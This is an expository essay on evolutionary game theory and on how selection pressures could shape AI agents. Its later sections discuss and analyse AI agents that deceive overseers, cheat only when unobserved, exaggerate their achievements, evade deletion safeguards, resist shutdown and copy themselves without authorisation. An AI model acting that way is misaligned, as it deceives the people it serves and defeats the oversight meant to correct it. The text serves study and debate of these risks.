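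A worse weakness of tit for tat is that it can't recover from accidents. Suppose two players use it and each makes the wrong move in 1% of rounds. After one accidental defection, the partner retaliates, and they take turns defecting until there is another accident. In the long run they cooperate with each other in only a quarter of the rounds, and each averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Making accidents rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the accidents that end the retaliation become rarer along with the ones that start it.

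An apology can end such a feud, as in the models of guilt, but so can a more forgiving rule. Generous tit for tat ignores a share $q$ of defections, chosen at random. With these payoffs, a partner who cheats once gains 2 immediately and loses $3(1-q)$ on average in the next round of a long game, so cheating becomes profitable once $q$ exceeds one third.

Under another rule, called "win-stay, lose-shift", a player repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by accident, that player gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

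| Rule | Average for two players using it, with 1% accidents | What a constant defector earns from it, without accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

Forgiveness therefore raises payoffs with other cooperators and lowers them against defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift is a borderline case, because when nobody makes mistakes, a constant defector earns as much from it as its users earn from one another. A version that is slightly slower to resume cooperation after mutual defection keeps the defector's payoff just below 3.

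Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of simple reciprocal rules. In a 1992 paper, tit for tat helped break up populations of defectors but then gave way to generous tit for tat. In 1993, they allowed rules that also depend on a player's own last move, and win-stay, lose-shift often took over. Tit for tat seems better at starting cooperation than at keeping it going.

### Extortion

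In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some simple rules can secure an unfair share of the gains from repeated cooperation, which researchers had long assumed was impossible. They discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player impose a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate zero-determinant strategy makes its user's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a fixed multiple of the partner's gain.

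For example, an extortioner who wants twice the partner's gain can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 8/9 if both players cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if only the partner defected
- 1/3 if only the extortioner defected
- 0 if both defected

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 1/9 and switches back with probability 1/3, so it cooperates in three times as many rounds as it defects. It averages $\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 5 = 3.5$, and the partner averages $\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 3 = 2.25$. The extortioner's average is 2.5 above the mutual-defection payoff, and the partner's is 1.25 above it. This two-to-one ratio holds for other partners too.

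| The partner cooperates | Extortioner averages | Partner averages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always | 3.5 | 2.25 |

An extortioner's partner does better the more it cooperates. According to *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), the partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner more than the payoff of 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The extortioner is the committed agent, since it follows its rule regardless, and a cold maximizer is the ideal partner for it to exploit because a maximizer will choose that best reply.

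When the partner understands the extortioner's strategy, the game becomes an ultimatum game, as *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains. The partner can accept the smaller share or hold out, which lowers both payoffs. Tit for tat has the same effect as holding out. It never falls far behind its partner, so over a long game their average payoffs are equal. But the extortioner's strategy makes its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 twice its partner's. These two conditions can hold together only if neither player gains anything, so each averages 1.

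People also hold out against extortion, at least for a while. In the first laboratory test, Christian Hilbe and colleagues had people play against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but people cooperated with them only half as often as with generous programs, so the generous programs earned more overall. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that these participants may have had too little time to learn, and reports a longer experiment in which extortion earned more. Holding out is useful only if the other side might give in, and people may need many rounds to learn that a program won't.

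### Winning every game and losing the population

An extortioner never does worse than its partner, but its success under selection also depends on how everyone else does. The extortioner above averages 2.25 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, who gets 1.63. In a large population of win-stay, lose-shift players, however, those players mostly meet one another and earn 3, so the extortioner falls behind. Extortioners also can't hold a population they have taken over, because they earn 1 from each other while a win-stay, lose-shift mutant among them earns 1.63.

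Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reached the same conclusion more generally in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). Extortion can help cooperation get started, but it is not the final outcome of evolution. An extortioner among constant defectors earns 1, as they do, so extortioners can become common by chance. A constant cooperator earns nothing from defectors but 2.25 from extortioners, which is more than extortioners earn from each other.

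In *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous zero-determinant strategies. Unlike an extortioner, the user of such a strategy bears the larger part of any shortfall from a payoff of 3. One version always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in the last round and 1/4 if it defected. Against a constant defector, its user averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89, so the user is 2.22 short of 3 and the defector 1.11.

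A generous player loses to a defector, but two generous players earn 3 from each other, so the defector cannot spread. No other rare mutant can spread in a large population either, because the fixed relationship between the payoffs means that a partner could get more than 3 only if the generous player did too, and the two payoffs in a round never add up to more than 6. But constant cooperators also earn 3 among generous players and can replace them by chance, after which defectors can return.

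Extortion does better in a few settings, such as very small populations, where hurting a rival matters more. With one extortioner and one win-stay, lose-shift player, the extortioner leads by 2.25 to 1.63. With two win-stay, lose-shift players, each of them averages 2.31 and the extortioner falls behind.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found that extortion can persist between two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Hosts play only against microbes, so extortionate hosts never play each other. If the microbes evolve faster, they adapt to the hosts by cooperating more, and the hosts keep the larger share because their slowness to change works as a commitment.

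Recognition can protect extortioners too. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that zero-determinant players normally evolve into less coercive ones. But they can be stable, and still exploit others, if they have enough information to recognize their own kind, because they can then avoid the losses they would otherwise inflict on each other.

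### Saving the effort of deciding

All these rules are simple, but an agent could think a little or a lot before following them. A separate argument is that agents do better when they don't think each case through. It has been used to explain why people cooperate even when they meet only once.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) ask how sure a player should be that a meeting is the only one before treating it that way, since nobody can be certain. Suppose the partner will cooperate until the first defection and then never again, and that a repeated game has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round. A player who mistakenly cooperates in a single meeting loses 2 points, while one who mistakenly defects in a repeated game loses 16. A player should therefore cooperate unless it is at least 89% sure that the meeting is a single one. But a cold maximizer would do the same, by ordinary calculation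 under uncertainty.

Adam Bear and David Rand added the effort of thinking in a 2016 model, which *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends. A share $p$ of meetings have future consequences. In those, both players get 3 if both cooperate, and otherwise neither gets anything. The rest are single meetings, in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the partner gets 4. An agent can act on intuition, which is the same in every meeting, or give up some payoff to deliberate and learn which kind of meeting it is in. The amount it must give up varies at random between 0 and 1, for instance because the agent is sometimes in a hurry.

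If an agent's intuition is to cooperate, deliberating helps it only in single meetings, where defecting raises its payoff by 1. Deliberation therefore raises its payoff by $1-p$ on average, and the agent deliberates when the effort would lower its payoff by less than that. If 60% of meetings have future consequences, it deliberates 40% of the time. It then defects in 40% of single meetings and cooperates in the rest, although cooperating in a single meeting always lowers its payoff.

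This type is stable when $p$ is above one quarter, and selection favours it when $p$ is above about 0.3. Agents that defect without ever deliberating are also stable, but selection favours them only when repeated dealings are rare. In the original model, selection never favoured agents that defect by intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate. Such an agent gains from deliberating only if its partner also deliberates, and each does best to deliberate slightly less than the other, until neither deliberates at all.

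Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this result depends on assuming that the payoff lost by deliberating is equally likely to take any value in the range. Suppose instead that deliberating loses an agent 0.1 in nine meetings out of ten and 2 in the tenth, and that only 20% of meetings have future consequences. In a population of agents that defect by intuition and deliberate when the loss is 0.1, deliberating gains an agent $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 0.54$, which is more than the loss, so they keep deliberating. When the loss is 2, cooperating by intuition would gain the same 0.54 but give up 0.8 in single meetings, so defecting is the better intuition. These agents are stable, and they never cooperate in a single meeting.

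Jagau and van Veelen also allowed for a cautious cheat, who defects first and cooperates only if the game continues. If partners are forgiving, this option weakens the case for cooperating when unsure whether the game is repeated. Against tit for tat, with $w$ again at 0.9, a cautious cheat expects 29.3 in a repeated game, only 0.7 less than from cooperating throughout. If there is no second round, defecting gains 2. The player should therefore cooperate at once only if it is at least 74% sure that the game is repeated, compared with 11% against the unforgiving partner. They also point out that people may meet often but rarely have much at stake, so even neighbours may have little reason to cooperate in the dealings that matter most.

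Bear and colleagues find that agents deliberate less and rely more on intuition if they sometimes mistake a repeated game for a single meeting. In their model, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time should stop acting on its deliberations once three quarters of meetings have future consequences, even if deliberating takes no time or effort. A cold maximizer that knew its own error rate would reach the same conclusion, because its judgement that a meeting is a single one would be wrong one time in four, and a mistaken defection loses three times as much payoff as a mistaken cooperation.

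The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can also predict better than elaborate methods when data are scarce. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best on 20 problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The rule compares the schools on the most reliable clue and uses only that clue if they differ. If they don't, it goes on to the next one. Multiple regression gives every clue a weight. On the cases used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, because regression had fitted some of its weights to chance patterns in a small sample.

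Faster computers don't remove take-the-best's advantage, because they don't supply more data. But a cold maximizer can also use take-the-best, and stop using it when more data arrive. The result therefore supports simple methods of estimation, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to keep a promise at a loss.

### Does intuition favour cooperation?

Bear and Rand's model predicts that people will cooperate more in single meetings when they rely on intuition. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand 2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters encouraged either intuition or deliberation, for instance by limiting the time to decide. Consistent with the model, intuition increased cooperation by about 17% where cooperating could not benefit the participant, and made no significant difference where it could.

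A large replication of one of the best-known experiments did not find that people give more when they decide quickly. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) combined data from 21 laboratories in which people had to decide, either quickly or after a delay, how much to give to a common project. In the original data, people gave 8.6 percentage points more under time pressure. In the replication, they gave 0.4 points less.

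When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who had missed the time limit, as the original analysis had done, the effect reappeared at 10.4 points. But this removed about two thirds of the people under time pressure. The rest were people who decide quickly, and they may have been more generous to begin with. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with this kind of selection and no causal effect.

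Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, asked people for a quick first answer and then a considered one. Over seven studies, people who ended up making a selfish choice had usually made it in their first answer, and so had people who ended up making a generous one. If this is right, people differ in their intuitions and have no general tendency to be kind before thinking and selfish afterwards. The models may still describe what selection would favour under their assumptions, but human behaviour gives them less support than it seemed to in 2016.

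### Cooperating without looking

In Bear and Rand's model, nobody can see whether an agent has deliberated, so intuition's only advantage is that it saves effort. If others can see agents deliberate, those who do may also lose partners. People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to read a draft more than one who first asks how long it is.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, model a repeated game in which the first player receives an envelope each round. It contains the amount she could gain by defecting, which is usually low but sometimes high. She may look inside before she decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then continues or ends the relationship.

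Suppose the first player gains 1 each round she cooperates and there is a 0.9 chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 10 to her. Defecting would bring her 2 in 80% of rounds and 30 in the rest. If she looks and finds 30, she will defect, because 30 is more than 10. The second player gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she defects. He would average $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$ a round with someone who defects only when the temptation is high, so he is better off leaving anyone who looks.

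If she doesn't look, defecting brings her $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 30 = 7.6$ on average, which is less than 10. She therefore prefers to cooperate, and he can safely stay. In general, cooperation depends on not looking when

$$p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h \leq \frac{a}{1-w} < c_h$$

where $a$ is what she gets from cooperating, $c_l$ and $c_h$ are the low and high temptations, and $p$ is the probability of a low one. Hoffman and colleagues also ran simulations from random starting populations, and cooperation without looking could emerge there without anyone having planned it. Permanent defection remained possible too.

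They use the model to explain why people dislike friends who keep count of favours, and why voters distrust politicians who consult polls before taking a position. In a variant of the model, looking reveals whether the two players are likely to meet again. This gives a reason for cooperating even in single meetings, because someone who never checks whether a meeting will be the last is a safer partner than someone who does.

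A cold maximizer would leave the envelope closed as well. Staying ignorant is a form of precommitment that doesn't require changing what the agent wants. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to a single meeting in which the partner can leave after seeing whether the first player looks. A player who hasn't looked can judge only by averages, so she will cooperate if cooperation is profitable on average. But if somebody tells a cold maximizer that the envelope contains 30, it will defect, while an agent with a strong enough aversion to cheating will not.

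*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people avoid calculating in order to seem trustworthy. Participants could help someone without first checking what it would cost them, or after spending little time considering the cost. They calculated less when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

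This evidence has also weakened. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments, including one by Jordan and colleagues. They recruited 1,826 people for it, compared with 735 in the original, and found no significant effect. They tested only one result from each paper, so the failure counts less against Jordan and colleagues' other results.

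Easier computation reduces the effort saved by not calculating, but not the value of the trust that not calculating can earn. In Bear and Rand's model with 60% repeated dealings, an agent for which the effort of deliberating never takes more than 0.4 off its payoff would always deliberate, and would never cooperate in a single meeting. Looking into the envelope carried no such penalty to begin with, yet the player still did better by leaving it closed because this earned her partner's trust. That trust is worth as much to a fast calculator as to a slow one, but the fast one may find it harder to earn because it could look and decide without a hesitation that a partner might notice. Its partner would need some other assurance that it had not looked, or that it would cooperate whatever it saw.

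## What does the selecting when the agents are AI systems

In most of the models so far, agents that earn more leave more offspring or are imitated more. With AI agents, people still largely decide which ones to keep, copy and change. An agent that loses every negotiation can still spread if buyers like it, and a developer can withdraw one that earns a lot. An AI agent's material payoff is therefore the number of its copies, and money counts only if it leads people to make more copies.

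### What varies and who copies it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training. An agent built on the model also has a system prompt (standing instructions it receives before every task) and often a stored memory and tools such as a web browser. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list the parts a new agent can inherit from an old one, including prompts, memories, tools and code. They also list factors that may determine which variants persist, such as test scores, user engagement and market success.

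Developers select AI systems by choosing which models to release, businesses by choosing which to buy and how to instruct them, and users can copy one another's choices. For example, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a population of 512 users of AI assistants, where less successful users copy the choices of more successful ones. A habit of keeping promises might survive a developer's tests and then disappear because a business writes a different prompt.

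### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, all of which AI agents can meet: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends, so a program that puts people out of work can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

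His most direct argument compares two businesses. One tells its agent never to break the law, while the other tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. It will therefore tend to do better, and other businesses will copy it.

This is the same argument made for cold maximizers in general, and it has the same weakness. A supplier who knows that an agent cheats whenever it can may demand payment in advance.

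Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity and reputation can make selfish agents cooperate, but he thinks they would protect people only while people have something to offer. AI systems far more capable than any human might cooperate with one another and gain little from cooperating with us. He counts such systems as selfish even if they are altruistic among themselves. His prediction could therefore come true in a world of committed agents that keep their promises to each other and ignore people, so he is not quite predicting that cold maximizers will win.

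One of his proposed remedies is an artificial conscience, a part of the system that would stop it from doing harm. This would be a committed disposition that developers install on purpose. By his own argument, competition would work against a conscience that made the agent less effective, because another developer could leave it out.

### Dogs and airliners

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that Lewontin's three conditions also hold when people breed dogs. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but that his conclusion holds only for selection that nobody guides. They consider AI systems domesticated because people still control how those systems reproduce.

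*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive, and that the danger is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Hendrycks expects sycophancy too, because an agent that only appears useful can also be sold. A sycophantic agent is pleasant to its user but may still be dishonest with others.

Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding, arguing that people in a competitive market do not choose freely because they have to pick whatever keeps them in business. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

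The comparison with airlines works only where the customer is at risk. Passengers have good reason to avoid a careless airline because they are on the plane. But if an AI agent cheats a supplier, the business that chose the agent gains and the supplier loses. Regulation and liability could still protect the supplier, but the business's preferences might not.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They describe AI systems that reproduce without human supervision as "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition for survival and resources would then probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown.

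### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI evolution in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two kinds of selection. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control. In the digital environment Tierra, for example, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such environments have produced parasites, deception and arms races, although researchers keep them isolated.

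Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will keep AI systems under control as it has farm animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape, whereas developers select for intelligence, which may help AI systems deceive people and escape. Imperfect control makes this worse, because if a safeguard deletes most of the programs that copy themselves without permission, the survivors will be the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

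In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The PNAS paper also argues that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred medieval dogs and crops without a central plan. He thinks that having breeders with different aims makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over. If he is right, this variety of aims would also weaken the pressure that leads Miller and colleagues to predict that competing systems' goals will converge.

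He concedes that some people will select AI systems that are addictive or that attack others, but he calls this breeding by people with bad intentions. That label matters for deciding whom to regulate, but it matters less for predicting which dispositions will spread, because an agent that is good at evading filters becomes more common whether a spammer copies it or it copies itself.

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in PNAS in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledged that this ability did not evolve, but said it makes an ecosystem possible.

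Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years. He also argued that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong. If customers keep the agents whose reports please them, agents that exaggerate their achievements will be copied more than agents that admit failure. Boudry noted that developers retrain models that deceive people, but they can do so only when they notice the deception, so the agents that pass a test for lying include some whose lies nobody caught.

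Boudry's argument is stronger on how close the danger is. A program that can copy itself has not yet been through the many generations of competition that the feral scenario requires. Both sides want to prevent that competition from starting, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### A market that made its agents worse

Most of this debate relies on analogy, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, such as $(60494 \times 65125) - (15306 \times 43936)$.

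Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, Pilgrim and colleagues picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

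Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received information about the payment rule. The agents also had no memory or feedback, so they could not plan how to survive.

Rewriting might change the prompts in a particular direction even without selection. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. They ran each condition ten times.

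| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers bring a fine | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate. If so, this tendency could explain about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but final token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, final accuracy and token use were both significantly lower than in the neutral condition.

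The payment rules explain why the populations changed so quickly. In the market with fines, an agent with 37% accuracy loses 215 units a round on average and goes bankrupt after about five rounds. It breaks even at 80% accuracy and gains 70 a round at 94%. In the other market, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 a round. The average agent in the final round wrote 160 tokens and still lost 60 a round, so it was also heading for bankruptcy, but more slowly. In eight of the ten runs of this market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

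The token charge selected for short answers. This ruined accuracy, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because token use and accuracy were correlated traits, meaning that they tend to change together because they share a cause. A language model usually does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines and "Silence is mandatory" in the market that charged for tokens.

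These results support Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the selection criteria. They also show that having people set those criteria may not help much, since those people may not get what they want. Most businesses would notice if their calculator was wrong nine times out of ten, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that for some tasks nobody can check the answers, or nobody does.

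The experiment doesn't test emotion or commitment. The agents never dealt with one another, so none could gain by being trusted or feared. The results bear on commitment only through traits that correlate with it. If agents that write less also take less care to keep their promises, a charge for tokens would make them less reliable as well as less accurate. This is speculation, but Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more widely.

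Correlated traits could also protect honesty. Koliofotis suggests, for example, that the same emotion causes both honest conduct and its visible sign. With AI systems, though, developers might be able to separate the conduct from the sign by further training.

### What buyers can check

The models of visible and hidden preferences suggest what buyers of AI agents will select for, but applying these models to AI agents is an inference. The numbers in the examples below are made up.

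Suppose a developer sells an agent that does a customer's purchasing. An honest agent earns the developer 2 euros per customer. A dishonest one earns 6, because it also sends orders to suppliers who pay the developer a secret commission. Customers who discover this before they sign up go elsewhere. If they discover it with probability $s$, the dishonest agent earns $6(1-s)$ on average, so the honest one is more profitable when

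$$6(1-s) < 2, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{2}{3}$$

If customers can inspect agents well enough to choose honest ones, developers will copy those agents. But a cold agent could pass inspection by taking commissions only when nobody was checking. To select for a committed disposition, customers would have to find out what an agent does when it believes nobody is watching, for instance by examining its internal workings or running tests it can't tell apart from real work.

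A large customer base can make honesty profitable even when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose each customer is worth 100 euros in future business, and cheating one brings in 4 euros but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that all customers find out and leave. A trader with one customer gains 4 euros by cheating and loses 10 cents on average. A developer whose agent serves 10,000 customers also gains 4 euros by cheating one of them, but loses 1,000 euros on average. A cold developer would then choose an agent that never cheats, and the simplest way to get such an agent might be to train it to be honest in every case.

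But if buyers see only results, as Hendrycks expects, they may choose an agent that breaks rules even when it earns less in the long run. For example, suppose a law-abiding agent running a small business makes 100 euros a month, while another makes 110 by breaking rules but has a 1% chance each month of incurring a 2,000-euro fine. The fines average 20 euros a month, so the rule-breaker makes only 90 in the long run. Even so, 89% of the businesses that use it will get through the first year without a fine. A newcomer who copies whichever business made the most money that year will almost certainly choose the rule-breaker.

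Selecting AI systems by results can therefore favour hidden exploitation even when it is a bad strategy for the systems' buyers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry saw the same danger in judging AI systems by outward behaviour, since a short record of good results is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Alchian made a similar point about firms, whose long survival may be due to luck.

### Loyal to one side

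A business that sends an agent to negotiate is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. Principals have good reason to want an agent that never deceives them, but they may not want it to be as honest with everyone else.

In an ultimatum game over 4 euros, a principal gains from having an agent known to refuse anything below 2. If the agent refuses an offer, the principal loses the money it was offered. The agent loses nothing unless the principal replaces it, so refusing 1 euro may not reduce the number of copies made of it. Principals could therefore spread a disposition that looks like anger simply because it makes them money.

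Even if the other side can read the agent's prompt and see that the agent will refuse 1 euro, the principal might step in and accept. The threat to refuse works only if the principal cannot change the agent's instructions in time, or clearly would not. Similarly, in Fershtman and Judd's model, owners who gave managers an incentive to overproduce had to let the rival firm know about it.

In the trust game, a principal gains 2 euros from an agent known to be reliable and 6 from one that only appears reliable. Principals who care only about money would therefore favour agents that are honest with partners who can check and dishonest with those who cannot. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators behaved similarly, exploiting only those who would never retaliate.

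Trading partners could respond by refusing to deal with agents they cannot inspect. To support safety regulation, Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents record how each agent's prompts, memory and tools descend from earlier versions, and that each variant be signed and revocable. A signed record could also help a trading partner confirm that it is dealing with the agent it inspected, which would make an honest disposition more valuable to the agent.

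### Agents that copy themselves

In an ecosystem, selection would favour whatever helped an agent get computing power and avoid deletion, whether or not any buyer liked the agent. It might not even need intelligence, since the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any. Such an agent could behave like a cold maximizer without calculating anything, or it could have a fixed habit of attacking whatever tried to delete it.

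Exact copies of an AI agent have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, so selection favours helping them whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit exceeds the cost in the prisoner's dilemma used for Gauthier's agents, so a program that cooperates only with its own copies could spread there. This selection for helping copies would not extend to helping people, as Hendrycks warned. The program would have to recognize its copies reliably, because a variant that passed as a copy and defected would earn 3 each time, while the copies earned 2 from each other.

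## What experiments with competing AI agents show

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market did not interact with one another. Other researchers have had language models play against each other, most often in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Strategies written to order

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for this game instead of choosing each move. Earlier research had found that models choosing move by move miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their moves. Each model wrote 25 strategies when told to be aggressive, 25 when told to be cooperative and 25 when told to be neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned them all into computer programs.

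Willis and colleagues repeated this with three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game. The "refine" prompt also asked the model to criticize and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt described a real-life situation with the same structure as the game, such as a trade negotiation, and left out game-theory terms until the model had a plan.

The strategies competed in simulated populations of 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes, and for every match it drew one of the 25 strategies written for that attitude. Once every pair had played 1,000 rounds, the simulation copied one agent, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. Agents that had earned more were more likely to be copied. The process repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of error.

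These results are easy to misread without knowing each attitude's share of the starting population. If all three attitudes earned the same, chance would decide which one took over, and each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share. An attitude that began with 4 of the 12 agents would take over in 33% of runs, and one that began with 8 would take over in 67%. Selection favours aggression only if aggression takes over more often than it would by chance.

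Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four later models and ran each condition 500 times, compared with 100 in the original. The table shows how often aggression took over with the default prompt.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Start 33%, no errors | Start 33%, errors | Start 67%, no errors | Start 67%, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
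| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over was smaller than their starting share of the population in all 12 combinations of the four later models and three prompt styles. When populations started balanced, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs. The most common outcome was an all-cooperative population in 10 combinations and an all-neutral one in the other two. When aggressive agents started as two thirds of the population, they took over in 12% to 65% of runs.

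For Claude Sonnet 4.6, errors removed most of aggression's disadvantage, raising the figure from 12% to 60%, but they didn't give it an advantage, because 60% is still below 67%. Only three of the 12 combinations exceeded 67% when there were errors, at 70%, 73% and 77%, and all three used Gemini models. With 500 runs, chance could easily account for the 70%.

Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive players by hiding their aggression. Without errors, a player who breaks a long run of cooperation must be trying to exploit its partner. When errors are common, the break could be an accident, so the partner has less reason to retaliate. Errors also reduce what cooperators earn from each other, as they do for tit for tat. With the default prompt, the cooperative strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote earned 2.99 a round against one another without errors and 2.07 with them.

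Zúñiga Bolívar found larger differences between models from different companies than between successive models from the same company, although the two Gemini models also differed a good deal from each other. The differences between companies may partly reflect programming skill, since each company's model turned its own strategies into code.

### Aggressive agents that lose points

The next table shows what kind of agent lost these contests. It gives the average payoff per round, without errors, for strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the default prompt.

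| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive strategy earns | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| Cooperative strategy earns | 1.89 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

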